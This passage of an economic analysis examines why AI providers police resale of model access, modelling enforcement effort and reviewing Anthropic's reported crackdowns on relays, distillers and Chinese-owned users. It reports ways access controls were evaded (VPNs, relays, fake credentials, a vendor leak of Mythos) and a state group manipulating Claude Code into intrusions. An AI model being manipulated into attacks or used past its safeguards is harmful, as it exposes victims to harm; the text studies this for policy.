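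Some AI companies have gathered such records themselves. According to Ahn's account of Anthropic's report, the relay that MiniMax ran sold only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and didn't even offer MiniMax's own. This would be an odd choice if MiniMax mainly wanted to earn money from selling access. (Ahn discloses that he helps MiniMax sell its products in Korea.)

According to the same account, Moonshot AI secretly sent questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude more than 23 million times between May and July 2026. Users believed that Kimi had answered them. Moonshot got Claude's answers to genuine questions without having to buy records from anyone. One user had uploaded footage from several hundred security cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military buildings.

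## Does losing rents weaken the incentive to police resale?

The resale theorem doesn't apply to this question because Ali and colleagues' model leaves out policing. Ann can't pay to find out whether Bob has resold her kiln method, or to stop him. Whether she would try to prevent resale depends on what she would gain and what it would cost, and comparing the two requires another model.

### A simple model of policing

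The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy. They don't come from any provider's accounts.

Suppose a provider has found signs of a reseller and must decide how much effort to put into stopping the reseller. Let e, the level of effort, equal the chance of success, between 0 and 1. The cost is k·e²/2, where k measures how difficult policing is. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% therefore costs more than raising it from 10% to 20%. This seems realistic, since a provider can easily close the obvious accounts but has to work harder to find the well-hidden ones.

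What the provider gains by stopping him depends on three amounts:

- D is the rent that the resale would destroy.
- m is the margin the provider earns on its sales to the reseller, which it gives up by cutting him off.
- L is what the provider expects to lose in penalties and reputation if the resale goes ahead.

The gain is D − m + L, so the provider chooses e to maximise

e(D − m + L) − k·e²/2.

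More effort pays until the next small increase costs as much as it brings in, which happens when ke = D − m + L. The best effort is therefore

e = (D − m + L)/k,

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1.

If D is $10 million, m is $2 million, L is $1 million and k is $20 million, stopping the reseller is worth $9 million to the provider. Its best level of effort is 0.45, which means spending about $2 million for a 45% chance of success. If the provider has already lost the rent, D is 0 and stopping the reseller would leave it $1 million worse off, so its best level of effort is 0.

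Suppose the resale would also cause $15 million of harm to outsiders, perhaps because some of the reseller's customers use the model to attack other people's computers. Someone who cared only about preventing this harm would choose an effort of 15/20, or 0.75. But policing would also take cheap access away from harmless users. If they gain $5 million from the resale, counting that gain lowers the effort to (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5, which is still more than the provider would choose in either case.

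The table shows the provider's best effort in a few other situations, with k still at $20 million and the other amounts in millions of dollars.

| Situation | D | m | L | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent at risk | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Rent at risk, but the reseller is a very profitable customer | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Rent gone, reseller still pays a margin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rent gone, reseller pays only the cost of computing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
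| Rent gone, reseller pays less than the cost of computing | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.15 |

Losing the rent doesn't always reduce the provider's policing effort to zero. It does in the third row only because the reseller's payments outweigh the expected penalties. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, resellers no longer pay a margin either, and the provider has a weak reason to act. The provider has a somewhat stronger reason if the reseller is using computing without paying for it.

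### Before and after the rent is lost

A seller who expects resale to wipe out her rents has a strong reason to police it while she still has rents to protect. Her incentive weakens as she actually loses them. The theorem therefore does not imply that resale simply makes sellers careless.

For Ann, that period ends with the first leak. If Dora starts to resell the method after Bob has, Ann gains nothing by stopping her.

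Ann may not try very hard to stop leaks even before the first one. Suppose ten people could each leak the method, and any one leak would destroy a rent of $10 million. If she has a 90% chance of stopping each person, she has about a 39% chance of stopping the other nine, so stopping the tenth is worth about $3.9 million to her. If her chance with each is only 50%, she stops the other nine about once in 500 attempts, and stopping the tenth is worth about $20,000. Weak policing is nearly worthless here, so a seller who doubts that she can stop almost every leak may do best to ignore them all.

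Harm to outsiders can add up in a different way. If one criminal group buys a leaked exploit and a second group buys it a week later, the second may do as much damage as the first. Stopping the second sale would prevent that damage, although it would earn the original seller nothing. (If the first leak puts the exploit on a public website, it is too late to prevent either kind of loss.)

An AI provider's rents don't usually disappear so suddenly. Each relay takes only its own share of the business, so closing the fifth relay can protect as much rent as closing the first. A distilled model with published weights is closer to Ann's case, because once anyone can download it, blocking the next distiller of the same original model protects little rent. But the provider will probably release a better model within months, which will bring new rents, and what it has learned about catching distillers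 will help protect them.

The loss of rents lasts longer if rivals catch up with the provider and stay level. If those rivals sell the same dangerous capability to anyone, the provider also prevents little harm by policing its own customers. The worrying case is when several providers have competed away most of their rents but all still restrict the capability. A leak from any of them would then do a lot of harm but cost the company that allowed it very little.

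### When it pays to tolerate a reseller

For the relay described earlier that bought a billion tokens a month at list price, m was $10,400 and D was $2,080. The provider would have a financial reason to close the account only if it expected more than $8,320 a month in penalties and lost reputation. Stopping the five people who shared a $200 subscription was worthwhile even without any penalty.

Makers of ordinary goods face the same choice with grey markets, in which dealers sell genuine products through channels the manufacturer hasn't authorised. Rice Business' *How unauthorized markets can sometimes actually help business* gives the example of a shop in Taiwan that buys Nikon cameras in the Philippines, where they are cheaper, and sells them at home without a warranty. It reports Amit Pazgal's finding that such sales sometimes help manufacturers and retailers.

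Manufacturers knowingly tolerate a good deal of unauthorised resale. Bergen, Heide and Dutta (1998), in *Managing Gray Markets Through Tolerance of Violations*, surveyed managers at 37 machinery and electrical equipment makers that had given their distributors exclusive sales territories. They asked the managers how large a distributor's violations would have to become, as a percentage of annual sales, before the company dropped the distributor. The answers averaged 12.8% and ranged from 0 to 50%.

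Companies tended to be more tolerant if they found it hard to tell where a distributor was selling, and less tolerant if they had their own salespeople in the same territory. The policing model would predict both. Difficulty tracking a distributor's sales raises k, especially since, as Bergen and colleagues note, a manufacturer needs evidence that will stand up to a legal challenge. A company with its own salespeople can take over the distributor's customers, so it loses less margin by dropping the distributor.

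This evidence is modest because the correlations were weak (0.33 for the difficulty of monitoring and −0.25 for having salespeople), the sample was small, and managers were describing what they would do. It does show that we can infer little from a contract's ban on resale about how strictly a company will enforce it. When a distributor sells a machine tool in the wrong territory, it mostly hurts other distributors, but tolerating violations is more dangerous if the product is restricted access to an AI model.

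### Costly resale and harmful resale

Even a provider with large rents may concentrate on the wrong resellers from outsiders' point of view. To protect its profits, it should look for heavy use, unpaid computing and rivals collecting training data, but that search may miss a dangerous user who buys little and pays in full.

Suppose a vetted security firm lets an attacker use its account, and he spends $500 on tokens at the list price. With the earlier prices and costs, the provider makes about $360 from him. D is zero because the provider hasn't lost a direct sale, since it would have refused to sell to him. If the provider catches him, it loses the $360. Unless it expects a penalty or damage to its reputation, it has no financial reason to look for him, however much harm he might do.

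This doesn't depend on the resale theorem, since resale can't destroy a rent that the provider has chosen not to earn. Separately, resale may put the rent from vetted customers at risk, for instance if some of them buy from a reseller to avoid the paperwork.

| Resale | Provider's gain from stopping it, before penalties | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A rival laboratory distils the model | Large if the copy would take customers | Large if the copy has dangerous abilities without the safeguards |
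| Hobbyists share subscriptions | Moderate, and grows with use | Usually small |
| Students use a relay that pays list price | Negative if few would have bought directly | Usually small |
| An attacker rents a vetted customer's metered account | Slightly negative | Possibly very large |

The provider's interests and the public's align most closely on distillation, since blocking a distiller protects the provider's future sales and may also keep a copy without safeguards out of circulation. They align least in the last row. Detection differs too. Thousands of accounts sending similar requests leave a pattern, but one attacker's traffic may look like a security firm's normal work, and the provider would have to find out who was sending the requests or what they were for.

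### Rents as something to lose

L is fixed in the model so far. But a company's reputation is valuable mainly because of the future profits it brings, so L should also depend on the company's rents.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court can enforce only if its price is high enough to give it a continuing rent, which it will lose if it cheats. A firm whose price only just covers its costs has no rent to lose, so it will always cheat. Customers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality, so honest firms can't sell anything better.

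In a simplified version, suppose a firm can save $100 by cheating its customers once, after which they all leave for good. At a 5% interest rate, future rents of $5 a year are worth $100 today, so the firm stays honest if its rent is at least $5 a year. Rents of $3 a year are worth only $60, so the firm would cheat. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that the idea is old. Adam Smith thought that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because people had to trust them with precious metals.

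A provider's promise to vet its users is also hard for outsiders to check. Suppose its future rents are worth $100 million, and it has a 20% chance of losing them if restricted access leaks and causes harm. The expected loss from such a leak, L, is then $20 million, which in the earlier model justifies the maximum effort even if D and m are both zero. If competition or resale cuts those rents to $20 million, L falls to $4 million and the best effort falls to 0.2. Losing rents can weaken policing in two ways, because the provider has less to protect from the reseller and less to lose in a scandal.

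This result depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance of losing the rents. If the chance were 1%, L would start at only $1 million, and the best effort would be 0.05. Klein and Leffler assume that every customer immediately hears about the cheating and stops buying. When a capability leaks, the victims are often not customers. Someone would have to trace the attack to a particular model and then to a resold account. Even then, a customer who uses the model to process invoices may see no reason to leave.

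Researchers have tested this idea in banking. A bank's charter is its licence to operate, and it is worth more when competition is limited. American banks paid a fixed rate to insure their deposits, however risky their loans, so taking risks was attractive because the insurer would bear much of the loss. But a bank that failed would also lose its charter. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) hypothesized that growing competition had made charters less valuable, so banks had less to lose and took more risks. A 1988 version of the paper describes the data, which covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that risk did increase as charter values fell, though later studies have had mixed results.

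The banks resemble AI providers in that other people bear part of the harm when things go wrong, but the banks' punishment is much more certain. A failed bank loses its charter automatically, whereas a provider whose restricted model leaks stays in business unless its customers leave or a government shuts it down.

Credit-rating agencies are another example, since they depend on their reputation for accuracy. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P, those two agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

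Perhaps the closest parallel to harmful resale is vehicle emissions testing, because a driver benefits from a lenient inspection and other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities and found that facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they had failed.

These studies are about competition, which can affect behaviour in ways that have little to do with rents. A garage may pass a dirty car because the driver would otherwise go to the garage across the street, even if the owner has never thought about the value of his reputation. AI providers may face the same pressure, since a legitimate researcher tired of identity checks might switch to a provider that doesn't ask for them.

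Competition can also have the opposite effect, because customers who lose trust in a company can punish it only if they can switch to another. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* links competition between rating agencies to less inflated government credit ratings, in contrast to Becker and Milbourn's findings.

Large rents don't guarantee good conduct either. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, argues that well-established certifiers, such as auditors and rating agencies, have a reputation to protect but also know that customers can't easily leave. A dominant certifier can therefore save money by lowering its standards, as long as they stay just high enough to keep its customers. Barnett notes that prestigious accountants and lawyers failed to stop the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. By the same reasoning, a provider with a clear lead might neglect to police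 resale because its customers have no good alternative.

There is less evidence about AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that firms tend to under-invest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects, and that the market for general-purpose AI has these features. But it found no direct studies of safety investment in that market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

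So rents probably support good conduct when a provider could realistically lose them. If nobody is likely to punish the provider for a leak, higher rents increase its profits but don't make it more careful about that kind of resale.

### Making companies answer for their customers

If reputation isn't enough, the law can make a company pay for harm that its customers cause. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this gatekeeper liability when a private party could disrupt somebody else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. An AI provider can do this to a relay that uses its service by closing the account. But closing an account doesn't stop anyone from using an exploit that a customer has already downloaded, or a distilled model on somebody else's computers.

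The closest published relative of the policing model is Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*. They consider an online platform, such as a social network, which charges firms to reach its users. Some firms are harmful, and the platform can spend money to detect and block them, at a cost that rises with effort. Let p be the price a firm pays per user, θ (theta) the chance that a harmful firm injures that user, and w the damages the platform must then pay. If the harmful firms can't be priced out, the platform starts to look for them only if

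p − θw < 0,

that is, if each harmful firm costs it more in expected damages than it pays. In the policing model's terms, p corresponds to m and θw to L. There is no D, because the harmful firms don't resell anything. If the platform isn't liable and has no other reason to act, it makes no effort at all.

Suppose an honest advertiser gains $6 from reaching a user and a scammer gains $8. The honest advertiser causes an average of $2 of harm and the scammer $10, and victims can't collect anything from either. The platform charges $6, the most an honest advertiser will pay. Without liability, it earns $6 from each scammer, so it leaves them alone. If it must compensate victims in full, it loses $4 on each scammer, so it starts looking for them.

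Raising the price doesn't help, because the honest advertisers would leave first. The same is likely true of restricted AI capabilities, since an attacker may gain more from an exploit than a defender does.

The outcome changes if wrongdoers can pay damages. Suppose courts made each advertiser pay half of the harm it caused. The scammer's gain would fall to $3 and the honest advertiser's to $5. The platform could then drive the scammers away by charging $5, without having to detect them, and it would do so if they were less than 40% of advertisers. A vetted customer that rents out its account may have assets to pay damages with, but its anonymous users abroad probably don't.

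Hua and Spier also found that full liability can make a platform spend too much on policing. In the example, a scammer gains $8 and costs his victims $10, so society loses $2 if the platform lets him in. With full liability, the platform would lose $4, so it tries too hard to keep him out. Making it pay 80% of the harm would reduce its loss to $2, the same as society's. This result depends on counting the scammer's profit as a benefit to society. If we ignore the $2 he keeps after paying the platform, letting him in costs society $4, and full liability gives the right incentive. Ignoring the profit seems more natural when somebody buys access to a model to attack a hospital.

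*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds that platform liability can leave consumers better or worse off, partly because sellers take less care when the platform shares the cost of their mistakes. But liability also encourages platforms to screen sellers who couldn't pay damages themselves. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that economics doesn't justify a broad shield from liability, because platforms can profit from bad actors and now have automated tools to monitor them.

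### Other reasons to police resale

People who run AI companies may also want to prevent harm for its own sake. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty, which helps isolate the effect of money but describes many managers poorly. Suppose the provider cares about harm to outsiders one-fifth as much as about its own profit. Preventing $15 million of harm is then worth an extra $3 million to it. In the case where the rent is gone and the reseller still pays a margin, this raises the provider's best effort from 0 to 0.1. If the provider cared about outsiders as much as about itself, its best effort would be 0.7.

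Apart from their effect on incentives, rents also affect how much policing a company can afford. A company with large rents can more easily fund policing that earns nothing. A struggling company might care just as much about stopping resale but employ fewer investigators.

An organisation's form may also matter. Barnett observes that many of the most successful certifiers of consumer goods have been nonprofits or had other structures that limit what owners and managers can take out of the organisation. Such organisations seem to fail less often as certifiers, though Barnett doesn't claim that every certifier should become one.

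Another objection is that a provider may use one safeguards team both to protect its income and to prevent harmful use. The identity checks and traffic analysis that catch a distiller may also catch a relay that serves attackers. In the first example, the provider chose an effort of 0.45 to protect its income. If that effort works equally well against harmful use, it prevents on average $6.75 million of the $15 million in harm, at no extra cost.

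This is a good reason not to dismiss commercially motivated policing. But it also makes safety depend on the rent, because the $6.75 million of protection is lost if the rent disappears and the provider cuts the team. The overlap is also probably incomplete, since a system built to notice huge volumes of similar requests may miss a single careful attacker.

Finally, customers might pay for vetting. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the model gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. But the provider may invest too little, because it has to share the benefit with its customers.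 For example, it wouldn't spend $600,000 on an improvement that would save an agency $1 million if it could obtain only half of that saving through a higher fee.

Tsoy studies everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. The customers in that model also suffer from the errors themselves, while the victims of a resold capability may be strangers. Hua and Spier show why it matters who is harmed, in a version of their model about online shops where users can refuse to buy. Suppose vetting reduces the chance of a $20 injury from 30% to 20%. Buyers who see the vetting and would suffer the whole injury will pay $2 more. If 90% of the injury falls on other people, buyers will pay only 20 cents more. If buyers can't see how much vetting the platform does, the platform has little reason to do more than they expect.

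Competition doesn't remove this limit. In slides for a talk, Hua and Spier (2023) consider two platforms that compete for users who care about their own safety. When the harmful firms are the ones a higher price would drive away, close competition can make liability unnecessary, because the users are the potential victims and a safer platform attracts more of them.

Some buyers of restricted AI models have a stake in who else gets access. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software is safer if attackers don't have the same model. Suppose 50 banks would each pay $100,000 a year more for a model that rarely leaks. The provider then has up to $5 million a year to lose from leaks, even though it would never have sold anything to the attackers. To keep that income, it would have to persuade the banks that its vetting works, and they may find out whether it does only after an attack.

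## Which resale do providers police in practice?

Most of the publicly known enforcement is by Anthropic, and most of it targets people in China and companies with Chinese owners. We therefore know in some detail how one provider deals with relays and distillers. There is much less evidence about vetted customers who pass a restricted capability to someone the provider hasn't vetted.

### Keeping Chinese companies out

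Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China before September 2025, but a Chinese company could open an account through a subsidiary in another country. The ownership rule of 4 September 2025 formally prohibited this. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told the news agency AFP that no major American AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, since American providers already faced barriers in China.

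RTÉ reports that an Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue of the company's ban on sales to China-owned groups in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Hughes (2025) reports in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that the company understood it would lose some business to rivals. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.382 billion. If the executive meant $200 million a year, the ban put a little under 4% of revenue at risk, at that quarter's annual rate.

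Chinese companies found ways around the rule. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 2 July 2026 that Ant Financial, a payments company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they reached through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Other companies got access through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure cloud. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law.

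Ant and ByteDance were paying for their own staff, so strictly speaking this wasn't resale. But as with a relay, the people using Claude weren't the customers Anthropic thought it was serving. By then Anthropic was already monitoring signs such as the time zone of a user's computer, and targeting relays that forward requests through foreign accounts. The Free Press Journal quotes Anthropic's reply that it works with partners to identify and ban such accounts.

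The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* describes reports of hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag users based in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called the code a March 2026 experiment to stop account abuse. Alibaba then banned its own employees from using Claude Code. Anthropic didn't want Alibaba's business, but secretly checking users' locations may also worry customers it wants to keep or attract.

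In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users of its consumer accounts for a government ID and a live selfie. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that a new privacy policy formalised the checks from 8 July. Anthropic has since extended verification to businesses. It checks only some users, who may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during a routine check on the account.

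In August and September 2026 Anthropic expanded its systems for spotting violations and restricting the accounts responsible. It acknowledges that some users will get around them or come back with new accounts. Chinese law probably makes Anthropic's job harder. Qian explains that relays are illegal in China too, because they offer AI services without registering them. The authorities mostly leave small relays alone, but running one becomes riskier as it grows. Operators therefore have a reason to stay small, which leaves Anthropic with many small targets instead of a few large ones.

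### OpenAI and Google

Chinese users seem to find OpenAI easier to deal with than Anthropic. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, they can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. People who take the same precautions with Claude often report that Anthropic suspended their accounts without warning.

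Anthropic also describes itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. If that is correct, neither OpenAI nor Google had an equivalent rule in July 2026. But OpenAI does restrict access by location. In June 2024 it told developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries, including China. In April 2025, a year before Anthropic's ID checks, it began requiring organisations to verify an ID to use some of its models through the API.

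Google has joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in proposing a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. This may help against misuse, but it doesn't address who is using the model. Suspended accounts are a crude way to compare companies, because a provider can block a relay's servers without ordinary users noticing.

### What rule-breakers paid Anthropic

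The only figure for the revenue at stake comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares. Anthropic estimated in the version filed on 26 October that customers who had violated its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

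Anthropic added its full third-quarter results a week later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company had not been hiding them, because 26 days was too little time to prepare full statements to the standard of a prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for the nine months as $33.242 billion, so the flagged customers' 5% to 7% share was about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

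Anthropic's total covers income from customers who had broken either its usage policies or its commercial terms. That would include relays and distillers, but also fraudsters who use Claude to write scam messages, and a Chinese-owned company that uses its own account for harmless work. Anthropic didn't name the customers or divide the total by type of violation, so resale could account for most of it or very little. Some headlines still treat all of it as income from resale. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости, attributes up to $2.3 billion to buyers of grey-market access.

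Revenue is also a poor measure of how much these customers used the models. The five people who shared a $200 subscription in the earlier example used 100 million tokens, worth $1,440 at list price, but would add only $200 to the total. A relay that runs on free credits would add nothing. The estimate may therefore barely include the resellers who cost Anthropic the most, though it would fully count a company like Ant if Ant paid normal prices.

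The estimate also leaves out violations that Anthropic hasn't found, and the company expects to revise it as detection improves. The estimate may overstate the money from violations if a large customer broke the rules in only part of its work.

Anthropic had already booked this revenue for services it provided before it restricted the accounts. It expects the share to shrink and has warned that enforcement could slow its growth, but hasn't estimated by how much. Computing costs equalled 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, so if the rule-breakers were typical customers, they contributed about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion beyond the cost of computing, and more if some of the 48% went into training. That is a rough estimate of what Anthropic might give up, which in the policing model is m, the margin a provider loses by cutting off a reseller. It is a large sum for a company that reported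 an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed while the company was widening its enforcement. Revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by 47% from the second to the third, when it reached $16.956 billion. Another 144% rise would have brought it to about $28 billion. The $11 billion difference is nearly five times the upper bound on what rule-breakers paid in all nine months, so enforcement can explain only a small part of it. Mowshowitz points to stronger competition from OpenAI and to users' dislike of several Claude models. Anthropic attributed about $600 million in revenue reductions to new model pricing and contractual discounts.

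### Why did Anthropic tighten enforcement?

A provider might police resale for several reasons, and each would lead it to different resellers at a different time.

| Possible motive | Whom the provider would pursue first | When enforcement would tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting rents | Relays that win customers who would have paid full price | As those relays grow |
| Fear of distillation | Accounts that collect answers in bulk, especially for rival laboratories | After large campaigns |
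| Government pressure | Users whom the government objects to, even if they pay | After orders or threats |
| Scarce capacity | Heavy users who pay little | When servers are full |
| An approaching share sale | Violators whom investors or regulators would ask about | In the months before the filing |
| Concern about misuse | Dangerous users, even small ones who pay in full | As models become more dangerous |

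Anthropic had little reason to shut out Ant if it only wanted to avoid losing sales. It presumably earned a margin on Ant's corporate accounts, and it couldn't lose a direct sale to a company it refused to serve. In the policing model, this means m is positive and D is zero, so the provider's best policing effort is zero unless it expects a penalty. The Financial Times described action against relays that serve China, where Anthropic doesn't sell. Lost sales would better explain closing a relay that sells cheap access to programmers in Berlin.

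Distillation gives Anthropic a longer-term financial reason to police resale, because giving up some revenue now may keep a rival from taking customers later. Anthropic named distillation as a reason for the ownership rule in September 2025, months before its February 2026 report on three Chinese laboratories. According to The Free Press Journal, it also wrote to US senators accusing operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of a campaign in mid-June 2026. The wider detection of August and September followed soon after.

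Distillation doesn't explain all the account suspensions, because a distiller needs answers in bulk and many of the people who complain about being suspended seem to be individual users. Perhaps Anthropic can't easily tell a real person's account in Shanghai from one of several thousand fake ones, and closes both.

Government pressure could explain the timing in mid-2026. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had disabled them for all customers. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic complied but disputed that the government's findings justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's relations with the government were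 already poor because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The Financial Times reported the moves against relays the next day, and the new privacy policy took effect a week later.

The suspension suggests how expensive it can be to displease a government. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If a tenth of that had depended on the two suspended models and none of those customers had switched to another Claude model, losing them for 19 days would have cost about $240 million in revenue, comparable to the loss the executive expected from the ownership rule.

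*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company could face regulatory action and lose business if it failed, or merely appeared to fail, to keep foreign state actors from misusing its technology. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports a broader warning about the government's actions and attitudes towards the company. In the policing model, the risk of regulatory action and lost business raises L, the expected penalty, and a large enough L makes it worthwhile to turn away customers who pay in full.

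But the ownership rule, the experiment in Claude Code and the first ID checks all came before the June directive. Officials may have applied pressure earlier. Qian mentions a White House memo about distillation through proxy accounts, but it dates from 23 April 2026, more than seven months after the ownership rule.

Anthropic also had reason to save computing power. It arranges most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for short-term capacity when customers or researchers need extra. This might explain a crackdown on shared subscriptions, but a company that only wanted to free up its servers would have no reason to care who owned a customer or what time zone the customer was in. If Anthropic's servers had been full, closing accounts wouldn't have reduced its revenue, because other customers would have bought the capacity. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that enforcement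 could reduce revenue, which suggests that its servers weren't full, although companies tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

The share sale could have affected enforcement in either direction. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) dates the first paperwork to early June 2026, so the wider detection fell between that filing and the public prospectus. A company that must tell investors about its risks has reason to find out how much revenue comes from customers it may have to cut off. But it also has reason to delay cutting them off, since investors like growth and Axios reported that businesses were already becoming uneasy about their AI spending. The share sale probably better explains why the public learned about the 5% to 7% than why Anthropic closed the accounts.

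Concern about misuse is harder to test, because a company can sincerely want to prevent harm and also have a financial reason to do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the company played down in the prospectus how much it is willing to pay for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal business. Its readiness to lose revenue over the ownership rule somewhat supports this view. But the rule is poorly targeted at misuse, since it excludes an engineer at Ant working on payment software but not a criminal in a country that Anthropic serves.

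Fear of distillation and government pressure fit the record best, because they can explain why Anthropic turned away paying Chinese companies. They would lead a provider to look for rival laboratories and foreign state actors, but they give it much less reason to check whether a vetted American security firm has lent its account to an outsider.

### What vetted customers have to prove

Anthropic offers some models only to partners it chooses. It first gave Mythos to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller use of Fable 5.2.

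Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a general check that establishes who somebody is. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges. Somebody who applies for an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents and photographs.

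None of these documents shows what a person will do with the model. Providers presumably also ask about intended use when they run programmes for security teams or biologists, but they still have to take much of the answer on trust. They also have to trust the organisation to choose which employees get access.

This becomes harder as a programme grows. Suppose each of the 150 new organisations lets 20 employees use the model, and each employee has a one in 10,000 chance per year of passing access to an outsider. The chance of at least one leak in a year among those 3,000 employees is about 26%.

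### Why the provider can't see past the account holder

A relay attaches its own API key to every request it forwards, so the provider sees the name and payment details on the relay's account and its server's IP address. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* explains that relays use accounts that appear to be legitimate.

Anthropic can check a user's time zone if she runs its software on her own computer, but a relay can presumably remove or fake that information before forwarding her request.

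A large customer creates a similar problem without a relay. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that verifying an account identifies who signed the contract, not who is using the account in a company of 40,000 people. Weiss Ratings writes for investors and isn't an authority on security, but the point is sound. The article adds that because Anthropic also sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it would need their cooperation to check each user's nationality.

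Resellers can also get through an identity check. Suppliers in the relay market sell foreign phone numbers and fake credentials, and some exploit people who provide their own biometric data. If someone verifies an account with her own face and passport and then hands the account to a reseller, the account will pass the check because the documents are genuine.

The checks still make each account more expensive. Suppose a verified account costs a relay $50. That adds 1% to the cost of the usage if the relay can resell $5,000 worth before the provider closes the account, but 25% if it can resell only $200 worth. Identity checks are therefore much more effective when the provider also detects resale quickly.

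The provider can also examine what people ask. On an ordinary account, safeguards can block a dangerous question no matter who sends it, so a reseller gives its customers no more than they could get by buying directly. On a vetted account, the provider relaxes some safeguards because it trusts the account holder. If the holder lets an attacker use the account, the attacker avoids both the identity check and the safeguards that the provider relaxed.

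### Restricted access that reached outsiders

The clearest case of unvetted people using a restricted model doesn't seem to have involved a sale. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of people from a private online forum gained access to Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced that it would release the model to a limited number of companies for testing. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to help locate the model.

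The group kept using Mythos, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. If the report is right, even perfect vetting of Anthropic's chosen partners would not have prevented this leak, because the group got in through a vendor.

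According to Zhou, Anthropic has also told investors in general terms that its measures for complying with export controls hadn't always been effective, that third parties had circumvented its controls, and that it had voluntarily disclosed noncompliance. Export controls cover who may receive a technology at all, so this doesn't establish that anybody obtained a dangerous capability through a vetted customer.

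Attackers don't always need restricted access. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it identified a Chinese state-supported group that had manipulated Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attempts succeeded. Zhou notes that the attribution is Anthropic's own.

### A warning about resold access

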